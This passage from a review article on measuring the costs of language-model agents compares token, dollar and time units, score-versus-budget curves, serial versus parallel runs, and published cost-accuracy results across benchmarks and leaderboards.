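The sum includes every kind of staff involved. Because wages differ between employers, Gui recommends reporting hours as well as dollars, and calculating the cost at low, middle and high wages. If the cheaper option changes within that range, the result depends on the assumed wage and is weak evidence about the systems. Gui also warns against counting the same labour twice, for example by adding reviewers' wages to the price of a service that already includes review.

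Peng and colleagues' study has a second half that shows the effect. For the next 28 days the developer switched to GLM, an open model, on the company's own hardware. The number of changes that repaired faulty code rose from 113 to 275. At 15 minutes each and $35 an hour, that adds $989 to the cost of the Claude period and $2,406 to the GLM period. GLM was still about 40% cheaper overall if the company charged the developer only for a standard working month on shared hardware, and it stayed cheaper when Peng and colleagues varied the wage, the repair time and the hardware price. If the developer had to pay for the machine around the clock, GLM was always more expensive. So the result was not sensitive to wages, but it did depend on how the company divided the cost of its hardware. The study had only one developer, who was also its first author. (What an undetected error costs is a separate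 matter, which belongs with the value of a success.)

### Dollars, tokens, operations and time

Dollars are the natural unit for a buyer, and the only unit that can combine the costs of tokens, GPUs and wages. But a price also reflects the seller's margin, discounts and business strategy. Park and colleagues paid a 10% surcharge for running models through Amazon in one region, and the GPT models they used cost up to twice as much per token once the input passed 272,000 tokens. Discounts can matter even more. Peng and colleagues calculate that a 45% discount on Claude would have eliminated GLM's advantage on shared hardware.

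Kapoor and colleagues advise researchers comparing model designs against measuring cost in dollars, because prices change over time and a large company's scale can let it charge less for the same work. But a developer choosing a product needs current prices, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts alongside the dollar figures so that anyone can recalculate the cost later.

Price per token can mislead readers about what an agent costs to run. In Peng and colleagues' study, Claude cost $0.57 per million tokens and GLM on shared hardware cost $2.83. But the bill for Claude was $8,785, compared with a hardware charge of $2,560 for GLM, because the Claude agent processed 17 times as many tokens. GLM's cost per token also depends on how busy the machine is, since the company pays for the hardware by the hour.

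Token counts don't change when a provider changes its prices, so they are useful for tracking one model over time. They are a poor way to compare models of different sizes, because a larger model does more computation per token. In Park and colleagues' price list, a million tokens of uncached input cost $0.11 for GPT-6-Luna and $4.40 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Even for a single model, the token count can differ by a factor of more than 100 depending on the definition. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, add up all input and output, cached or not, which would give 15.3 billion tokens for the 28 days with Claude. Sonthalia and colleagues count cached input at a tenth and output at double, which would give 1.67 billion. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) also counts cached input at a tenth but leaves out output, which would give 1.63 billion. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports "fresh"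 tokens separately from cache reads, and the fresh tokens would come to 129 million.

Liu and colleagues defend counting all tokens, including cached ones. They argue that a model can read only a limited amount of text at each step, so total and uncached tokens grow in proportion over a long run. On a logarithmic axis, switching between the two counts moves an agent's curve sideways without changing its shape. This argument is reasonable for one agent over a very long run, but it doesn't justify using total tokens to compare agents that use the cache to different extents, because their curves would move by different amounts.

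Counting computing operations, the individual calculations the hardware performs, comes closer to measuring the work itself. A common approximation is two operations per token for each active parameter, an internal number the model uses to process that token. Outsiders can't apply this to models whose size is secret, such as Claude. Operation counts are also a poor guide to price. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Mixtral 8x7B has about as many active parameters as Llama 2 13B but cost twice as much from one provider in June 2024. Operation counts are best for comparing designs when the researcher controls the hardware.

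Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting for the answer. It depends on the provider's hardware and how busy that hardware is, and an agent can save time by running several copies of itself at greater expense. A model's writing speed is not a reliable substitute for elapsed time. Peng and colleagues found that GLM produced text about 2.8 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8, but the typical gap between saved code changes was 12.7 minutes with GLM and 5.9 with Claude. They suspect that repairs took up the time saved, although they didn't measure how long whole tasks took.

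### Whose costs count

Health economists begin by choosing a perspective, which determines whose costs a study includes. This choice can change the result a great deal, as adding costs to society did in the eye-screening study.

The cost of running an agent depends on whose cost is counted. Suppose a company pays $10 for an agent's run and $15 for an employee to check the result. The model's developer spends $6 on hardware, electricity and staff for the run, and the run's carbon emissions cause $0.50 of damage. The buyer's cost is $25 and the developer's is $6. The cost to society is $21.50, which is the sum of the developer's $6, the $15 of employee time and the $0.50 of damage. It excludes the other $4 of the agent's price, which goes towards the developer's past expenses and profit, because paying it uses up no additional resources.

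If a run costs the developer $6, a price cut from $10 to $8 would help the buyer but leave the cost to society the same. A price below $6 would mean the developer was subsidising the run, and a frontier based on that price would make the agent look more efficient than it is. Outsiders can rarely check for a subsidy, because providers publish their prices but not their costs. Most benchmark reports can therefore measure cost only from the buyer's perspective, and they should state this.

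Companies that run their own models can see more of the costs. Peng and colleagues estimated that electricity and cooling cost $813 over the 28 days with GLM, though they put no price on carbon emissions. API customers, who use a model over the internet and pay by the token, already pay for electricity and cooling through the token price, so adding them separately would count them twice.

### One-off costs

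Some costs arise only once, such as building a scaffold or searching for a good prompt. If these one-time costs total F and each task costs v to run, the average cost per task over N tasks is v + F/N. A $5,000 scaffold adds $50 per task over 100 tasks and 5 cents per task over 100,000. In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, searching for shorter prompts made an agent cheaper overall than the standard method after 1,350 tasks.

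Sonthalia and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which the job was to judge how well the product matched the shopper's search in 2.62 million pairs. Asking Claude Opus 5 about each pair would have cost an estimated $17,273, or about two-thirds of a cent per pair. When the same model worked as an agent and built its own classifier, the whole job cost $26.28, not counting the GPU. If a classifier for a smaller job took as much work to build, it would pay for itself after about 4,000 pairs. The classifier was less accurate, scoring 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for asking the model directly.

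Gui proposes counting a cost only if it differs between the options and has a checkable record, such as an invoice or time sheet. The cost of a custom scaffold meets both conditions. The cost of originally training a model that thousands of customers share does not, unless the evaluator states a rule for dividing it up. Gui adds that a cost common to all options can still affect the ranking if the options produce different numbers of usable results and the evaluator divides cost by results. An ICER between two agents avoids this problem because the common cost cancels out.

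Benchmarks can also spread costs in ways that real users don't. Kapoor and colleagues describe NovelQA, which gives the model all its questions about a novel at once, so the questions share the cost of reading the book. Tested that way, a system that looked up relevant passages cost half as much as one that read the whole novel. When questions were asked one at a time, as a reader would normally ask them, the lookup system cost less than a twentieth as much. Prompt caching has since become common and would narrow the gap when questions come in quick succession, but the evaluator still has to choose a realistic pattern of use.

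### How often researchers publish costs

The best figures on cost reporting come from a neighbouring field. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 comparisons of methods for scientific analysis, such as neural networks, conventional statistics and physical simulations, from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. Of these comparisons, 87% had numerical data on performance, 45% had numerical data on cost, and 40% had both. The papers used 239 different measures of cost, so even the published costs are often hard to compare.

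These comparisons don't concern language-model agents. Even for the field they cover, the 45% is probably too high, because a paper had to give some indication of cost, if only in words, to be included. Manso and colleagues found no sign that papers were more likely to give numerical costs when AI performed better, but that doesn't show whether authors leave out costs that look bad. Their data give some reason to suspect that authors do. Numerical costs were available for 46% of the comparisons in which AI replaced a simulation, where it was usually cheaper, and for 36% of those in which it replaced conventional statistics, where it was usually more expensive. Differences between scientific fields could also explain the gap.

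### What a cost report should state

Health economists have a checklist for this purpose. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, known as CHEERS-AI, adapted an existing 28-item standard to treatments and tests that use AI. They surveyed experts in three rounds and added ten new items. The checklist covers medical uses of AI, so applying it to benchmarks is an analogy, but several items carry over easily:

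| CHEERS-AI item | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Comparators (7) | Model version, scaffold, reasoning setting and budget |
| Perspective (8) | Whose costs the figure covers, and why |
| Time horizon (9) | Number of tasks that share the one-off costs |
| Resources and costs (14) | Tokens by type, tool fees, experiment compute, hours of checking, set-up and maintenance |
| Currency and price date (15) | Currency, dates of the runs and prices, and any discounts |
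| Uncertainty (20, 24 and AI 9) | Spread of costs across repeated runs, and totals at other prices and wages |
| Implementation (AI 10) | Hardware, software and staff that a buyer would need |

Cost reports for agents also need to state how the evaluator priced cached tokens and whether the total includes failed and discarded runs, two items that the medical checklist doesn't need. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark of exhaustive searching, covers much of this in a short paragraph. It gives the date of its prices (November 2026), states that they are the providers' standard rates, and counts cached input, reasoning tokens and every call made by the agent's helpers.

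## How an agent's score changes with its budget

After deciding how to count costs, an evaluator needs to find the agent's score at each budget. Testing every budget separately would be expensive, so evaluators often run the agent with one high limit and record how much it had spent when it succeeded.

### Measuring the curve

Suppose an agent makes five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens, and two fail. The same five runs give a score of 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 2 million and 60% with 10 million.

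A run that hasn't succeeded by the cut-off counts as a failure, even if it succeeds later. An evaluator who left out unfinished runs would get a score of 100% at 2 million tokens, because the only two runs that finish by then both succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues define the curve this way. If run i ends with a score of sᵢ and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

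and the capability curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all the runs.

The budget is a limit, so average token use is lower than the budget. With a limit of 2 million tokens, the five runs use 7.9 million in total, an average of 1.58 million. A cost-performance frontier should use the average because that is what a buyer pays for.

This method credits the best answer so far, so the curve can never fall. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer in the run was right, even when the model could not identify it. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.

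An agent's score partway through a long run may also differ from what it would score if it knew its budget ended there. An agent that expects to have 10 million tokens might use the first million to read code, while one that expects only a million might try a quick fix immediately. The size of this effect is unclear. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate robots, warns that its token curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, not how agents would do if instructed to work within each budget.

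*OpenRUA* used separate runs to compare reasoning settings. With the same agent and GPT-6 Astra, moving from medium to high effort raised the success rate from 62.5% to 69.0% and cut the average cost of a run from $11.80 to $10.00. High effort therefore dominated medium effort, which a curve drawn only from the medium-effort runs could not have shown.

### What the AI Security Institute found

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They ran each model ten times per task with the same simple scaffold, which summarised the history when it grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In five runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. A run ended early if the model kept submitting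 the same answer.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget evaluators usually allow and the highest budget in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, the starting point is the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
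| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained a good deal up to 10 million tokens and little after that. AISI reports that between 1 million and 10 million tokens, scores rose by about 25% on those two benchmarks and about 22% on the mathematics and academic ones (where Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million). These appear to be relative increases. FrontierMath's average, for example, rose 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62.5%, which is a relative increase of 23%.

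The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because each of its 12 tasks is worth more than eight points, and the gain varied widely between models.

The study also reused AISI's data on two cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 hacking puzzles and a long simulated attack on a company network. On the puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's March 2026 analysis, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points.

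HealthBench scores, by contrast, plateaued early. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. Humanity's Last Exam fits this explanation only partly. Its scores rose by 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right, but they also rose by 8.3 points when models had neither feedback nor tools. Some of the 8.3-point gain may come from the scoring rule, since a model that submits a dozen different answers has more chances to include the right one.

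Newer models gained mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. They solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, including the hacking puzzles, and were more consistent on all but HealthBench. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on all but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

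Readers can rarely tell where a published score lies on the agent's score-budget curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, developers' reports and leaderboards that described evaluations on these benchmarks, and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of a million each. Researchers call the first approach serial and the second parallel. The choice can change the score a great deal, and a report that gives only the total number of tokens leaves it out.

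McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs at the highest budget for each benchmark. A task counts as solved in the ten-run score if any run solves it. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs start to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs lead from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
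| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Short runs did well on the two question-answering benchmarks. One likely reason is that an answer there doesn't depend on a long series of steps. Another is that single runs seldom used their whole budget. Without feedback, at least 98% of single runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and a new run lets it start over.

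The HealthBench figure is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success here if it earned at least 38% of the available points. Checks against stronger graders showed large errors in both directions. The ten-run score depends on the best of ten grades, so errors that raise a grade matter more than errors that lower one, even if the errors cancel out on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only about one wrong answer in 2,000, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

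Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, found a similar advantage for long runs on tasks that give the agent regular feedback. On 17 of its tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in a continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs.

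The advantage may not last as runs get longer. Liu and colleagues measured four agents on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per run. They used Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side's odds of winning are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points. The agents improved faster than this at first, but more slowly at the largest budgets.

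Liu and colleagues propose ending a run and starting a new one when the run's rate of improvement falls below that of independent attempts. On a shape-packing problem, that point came at 38 million tokens for the model Kimi K2.7, which meant three runs for a budget of 100 million. With that budget, three runs scored 264 points higher than one run and 355 points higher than ten, so ten runs did worse than one, as in *EdgeBench*. But the switching point for the whole benchmark didn't match the one for this problem, so an evaluator would need the problem's own curve before choosing how to divide the budget.

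### Why longer tasks need bigger budgets

AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking puzzles, tokens rose roughly as a power of human time:

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb rises faster: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. If an hour's work took 3 million tokens, the fitted exponents would give only 40 million to 120 million for a 40-hour week.

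A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a low score may mean that the agent ran out of tokens, not that it lacked the ability. The simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in scores as the token budget increased. The choice of limit also affects how fast time horizons appear to grow.

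The relationship is only a rough guide because individual tasks vary widely around the trend and AISI has tested it in just two fields. The data also exclude tasks that no agent solved. If some long tasks are missing because they needed more tokens than the limit allowed, the true relationship may be steeper.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, an ICML paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be the paper AISI promised in its July report on breaking the curves down by task. It covers the same kind of curve, and two of its four authors also worked on the McFadyen study. Jorgensen and colleagues find that an agent's successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the curve for a single task is a steep S. They explain this shape by treating the run as a random walk towards the solution.

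A benchmark's score curve is the sum of many of these steep curves. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, which need about 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 million tokens. Each threefold increase in the budget lets the agent solve one more task and adds 20 points, so the total looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The line goes flat above 10 million tokens because the agent has already solved every task. The slope and the plateau therefore depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent.

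This also explains why splitting a budget can fail. If a task takes about 3 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens each will almost never solve it, but one run of 10 million usually will.

### Summarising a curve in one number

A full curve is awkward to put in a headline or a league table, so evaluators often reduce it to a single figure. Their choice of figure can change which agent ranks higher. In the first comparison, which used two invented agents, agent A rose from 58% at $2 a task to 86% at $40, and agent B rose from 76% to 79%.

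| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $5 | 71% | 78% |
| Score at $40 | 86% | 79% |
| Score at plateau | none yet | 79% |
| Cost of reaching 75% | $15 | $2 |
| Cost of reaching 80% | $15 | never reaches it |
| Slope from $2 to $40 (points per tenfold increase) | 21.5 | 2.3 |

The score at a fixed cost is the easiest to measure and works well when the curves don't cross. In *EdgeBench*, five models finished in the same order at every checkpoint from 2 to 12 hours, so any of those limits would have ranked them correctly. But the curves of A and B cross, so which one scores higher depends on the limit.

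Reporting the score at the plateau avoids choosing a limit, but it is impossible for an agent like A that is still improving. It also requires a rule for what counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score. This converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into points per tenfold increase, and they call a curve flat if g is below 1. That allows a gain of only 0.3 points in the last doubling. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs with feedback and 60 without, so a single late success in either set adds 1.7 points and is enough to make the curve count as rising.

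Evaluators also disagree about how common plateaus are. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that scores levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined, whereas AISI's cyber curves kept rising. Differences in the tasks may explain this, since extra tokens stop helping sooner on a benchmark with only short tasks.

The budget needed to reach a fixed score is a useful measure for a buyer who knows what standard the work has to meet. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses it to evaluate a training method for coding agents that may retry a task after failing. On 500 software tasks, the original model needed an average of 8.22 million tokens per task to solve at least half, and the trained model needed 3.15 million. To solve at least 60%, they needed 13.57 million and 5.08 million. Training reduced the tokens needed by just over 60% at both targets,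 so that figure is a fair summary of the method's effect.

This measure cannot be computed if one agent never reaches the target, as with B at 80%. It is also unstable near a plateau. B scores 78% at $5 and 79% at $15, so a one-point error in its score could triple the apparent cost.

The slope shows how much an agent's score would improve with a larger budget, but not how high the score is. An agent that climbs from 5% to 30% has a steeper slope than one that starts at 90%, despite its lower scores. The slope also changes along the curve. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between 2 and 4 hours, 4.1 between 4 and 8, and 3.2 between 6 and 12.

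*EdgeBench* therefore fits an S-shaped curve to the average score,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid the time taken to get halfway there and β the steepness. This shape follows if the agent makes progress, per unit of log time, in proportion both to what it has already achieved and to what remains. The typical error was 0.39 points, against 0.72 for a straight line in log time. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers and the line has two, so some improvement was to be expected. Both fit well within the range of the data, but they part ways beyond it, because a straight line has no ceiling.

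Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March analysis, suggests another measure, cost per success. It is the cost of all the runs, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that it falls at first as the budget rises and then climbs again, and they suggest looking for the low point when choosing a budget. An invented set of 100 runs shows the pattern:

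| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 | $99 | $19.80 |
| $5 | 40 | $409 | $10.23 |
| $20 | 50 | $1,229 | $24.58 |

Cost per success is lowest at the $5 limit, but the higher limit brings ten more successes for an additional $820, or $82 each. That is worth paying if a success is worth $100. Someone testing for a dangerous ability would also miss those ten successes by stopping at $5. Cost per success is an average and has the same weakness as accuracy per dollar.

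### What high-budget testing costs

A single long run is affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs, which had a limit of 1,000 steps, cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Evaluations are expensive because they require many runs. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, or 535 runs. At $10 each, that would cost $5,350 for one model with one scaffold at one reasoning setting, and testing three settings would triple the cost. Time can also be a constraint. *EdgeBench* took about 38,000 hours of agent runs, or more than four years for one agent running continuously.

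Raising the limit mostly adds to the cost of failed runs, because successful runs can stop while failed ones often continue. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measured 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks. For every model, failed runs accounted for a larger share of the tokens than of the tasks, and for a typical model they took about twice as many rounds as successful runs. In the typical fit, doubling the rounds multiplied the tokens by about 3.2.

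### Predicting long runs from short ones

Evaluators can save money by stopping a run early and extrapolating the score. *EdgeBench* fitted its S-curve to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average score and predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. But Opus 4.8's score rose by only about three points in the second half of the run, so even a forecast of no change would have been fairly close. Stopping at 6.5 hours also saves less than half the running time. AISI would need to predict much further ahead to extrapolate from 1 million tokens to 50 million.

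The forecast also works only for averages over many tasks. Scores on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, and the fitted curve became less accurate as *EdgeBench* averaged over fewer tasks.

Jorgensen and colleagues save many more tokens by analysing each task's curve separately. They could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, whereas the full evaluation could use nearly 27 billion. But distinguishing two generations is easier than predicting what either would score at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve new tasks and that it is hard to predict which ones, and they conclude that evaluators will still have to keep raising the budgets for long runs.

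## What cost-accuracy comparisons of many agents have found

Comparisons of many agents usually report a single score and a single cost for each agent, not a capability curve. They still show how much more the high-scoring agents cost and whether a cheaper agent scores as well.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor and colleagues ran an early cost-accuracy comparison in April 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They chose three agents with high reported scores and public code. All three write a program, run it on example tests that come with the problem, and try again if it fails. LDB debugs the failed program, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes a comment on what went wrong before its next attempt.

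The baselines were much simpler. "Retry" prompts the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts differ more from the first. "Escalation" is the chain of four increasingly expensive models described earlier. Kapoor and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one attempt each. They ran every system on the whole benchmark five times. The table gives the main results, with the average cost of one run through all 164 problems.

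| System | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
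| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% | $0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |

Warming matched the best agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower, slightly below a single attempt by GPT-4. Almost all of the cost in these comparisons came from GPT-4 calls, so the ratios would stay about the same if GPT-4's price changed.

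Warming solved about six more problems than a single GPT-4 attempt for an extra 52 cents, or 9 cents per additional problem. LDB would cost $3.91 more than warming and solve less than a fifth of a problem more on average, which is far smaller than the variation between runs.

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of the two GPT models, in case the newer versions had seen the problems in training. The pattern was similar. LDB scored 91.2% for $9.31 and warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, while LATS cost $360. On one problem, the GPT-3.5 version of LATS was still running after five hours. Unlike in the first experiment, escalation beat a single GPT-4 attempt, scoring 87.6% for $0.42 against 86.5% for $2.94.

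The experiment undermines the claim that debugging and reflection caused the agents' high scores, because the papers that introduced the agents had not tested them against baselines like these. It doesn't show that such methods are useless, since HumanEval's short problems and example tests suit retries unusually well. Kapoor and colleagues say elaborate methods may still help on harder programming tasks.

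They also showed that a developer can design for low cost from the start. Their search for shorter prompts had the one-off cost described earlier, but it cut the running cost of a question-answering agent by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at about the same accuracy.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), much the same group, extended the comparison to harder tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They tested nine models on nine benchmarks of web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. HAL draws its frontiers as the straight-line hull and includes the option of running no agent.

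On average, fewer than a third of the models were on each benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model per token, was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive per token, was on it for one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. HAL's team didn't test Opus 4.1 on the ninth, Online Mind2Web, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

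HAL's results include two agents tested on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, that differed widely in cost. An agent that combined Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. An agent that combined GPT-5 with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, scored 42.3%, solving seven more tasks at about a ninth of the cost ($171).

It would be easy to conclude that Claude was the expensive choice, but HAL also tested each model with the other scaffold:

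| Model | With SeeAct | With Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the scaffold. Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 4.3 for GPT-5 and by 6.4 for Claude, while switching from GPT-5 to Claude multiplied it by only 1.4 with SeeAct and 2.1 with Browser-Use. Browser-Use also lowered GPT-5's score and raised Claude's, so a chart with one scaffold for every model would have put either GPT-5 or Claude first, depending on the scaffold.

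HAL also compared four models at lower and higher reasoning settings. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy. HAL and AISI varied different things, so this result may not contradict AISI's finding that scores rise with the token budget. For the Claude models, HAL's "high" setting allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while AISI let whole runs continue for millions of tokens. HAL also ran most agents only once on each benchmark, so chance may explain some of the smaller drops in accuracy.

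Some of HAL's reported costs are too high because they count cached tokens at full price. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software tasks, four configurations tied for first place at 54%, with reported costs from $259 to $1,790. All four used the SWE-Agent scaffold, which relies on prompt caching, so the real gap between them may be wider or narrower than reported.

The frontier also changes with the unit of cost. When HAL plotted accuracy against tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of its eight benchmarks instead of one, so its high price partly explains why it was rarely on the dollar frontier. Prices can also change quickly, as when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%.

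### Results from 2026

The models in HAL are now well behind the best available, but models with similar scores still differ greatly in cost. *InclusionMed* (2026), a November study by the InclusionMed Collaboration, tested 22 models on five medical benchmarks. The tasks include answering clinicians' questions, working in electronic health records, diagnosing difficult cases and handling insurance approvals. Each model's index score is the average of its five benchmark scores.

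Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 48.9 out of 100. Fable cost an average of $4.12 per task run and Opus $1.68, a ratio of about 2.5, the same as the ratio of their list prices for output and uncached input. Neither model was on the frontier. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 49.1, and it must have cost no more than Opus, because no other model could have kept Opus off the frontier. Cost therefore distinguishes only the two tied models and doesn't count against the top-ranked one.

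The widest cost gap was between Kimi K3, which scored 37.9 at $1.51 a run, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 36.9 at about 6 cents, roughly 1/24 of the price. Although their average scores were close, Kimi K3 succeeded in 22.7% of runs on the benchmark of insurance and care-coordination work, and Luna in only 9.3%. A hospital choosing an agent for that work should not treat the two as equals. It should also consider DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which succeeded in 21.3% of those runs and beats Kimi K3 on the whole index for less money.

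These costs come from token counts and list prices on 13 November. They leave out charges for search, other tools and the computers that agents worked on. For the four public benchmarks, they also leave out failed runs and retries. The study used one reasoning setting per model ("high" for 20 of the 22), so it doesn't show whether Fable at a lower setting would have kept its score and cost less.

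#### Costs from real use

Arena, whose website lets people use different models and vote on them, measures costs from its users' own work instead of a fixed benchmark. It divides more than 1.7 million agent sessions into tasks and calculates the cost of each one. A task might be arranging a piece of sheet music for the violin, including several rounds of changes before the user moves on. Arena then plots cost per task against a "net improvement" score.

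Unlike benchmarks, Arena has to correct for differences in session length. People stay longer with models they like, and later tasks in a session cost more because the model has to process a longer history. A simple average would therefore make popular models look inefficient, so Arena counts at most the first three tasks in each session. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the later tasks in long sessions, where an agent's handling of its history matters most. The figures may therefore understate costs for people who work in long sessions.

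Users can view the frontier for a cheap, typical or expensive task (the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost). These views help someone with a spending limit per task. A company budgeting for thousands of tasks needs the average cost, which a few very expensive tasks can raise well above the typical cost.

As in *InclusionMed*, the models' ranking depends on the type of task. Claude Opus 5 at its high setting led Arena's overall and office-work rankings, but GPT-5.6 Sol led for code. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both ranked respectably for code but more than twenty places lower for general chat.

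#### A government comparison

When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, it looked for an American model of similar ability and price to compare costs with. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

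Token prices alone could not have shown which model was cheaper, because that depends on the mix of tokens a task requires. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for uncached input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and about a fifth as much for cached input. CAISI's filter on token prices could also have excluded a model that is cheap to run.

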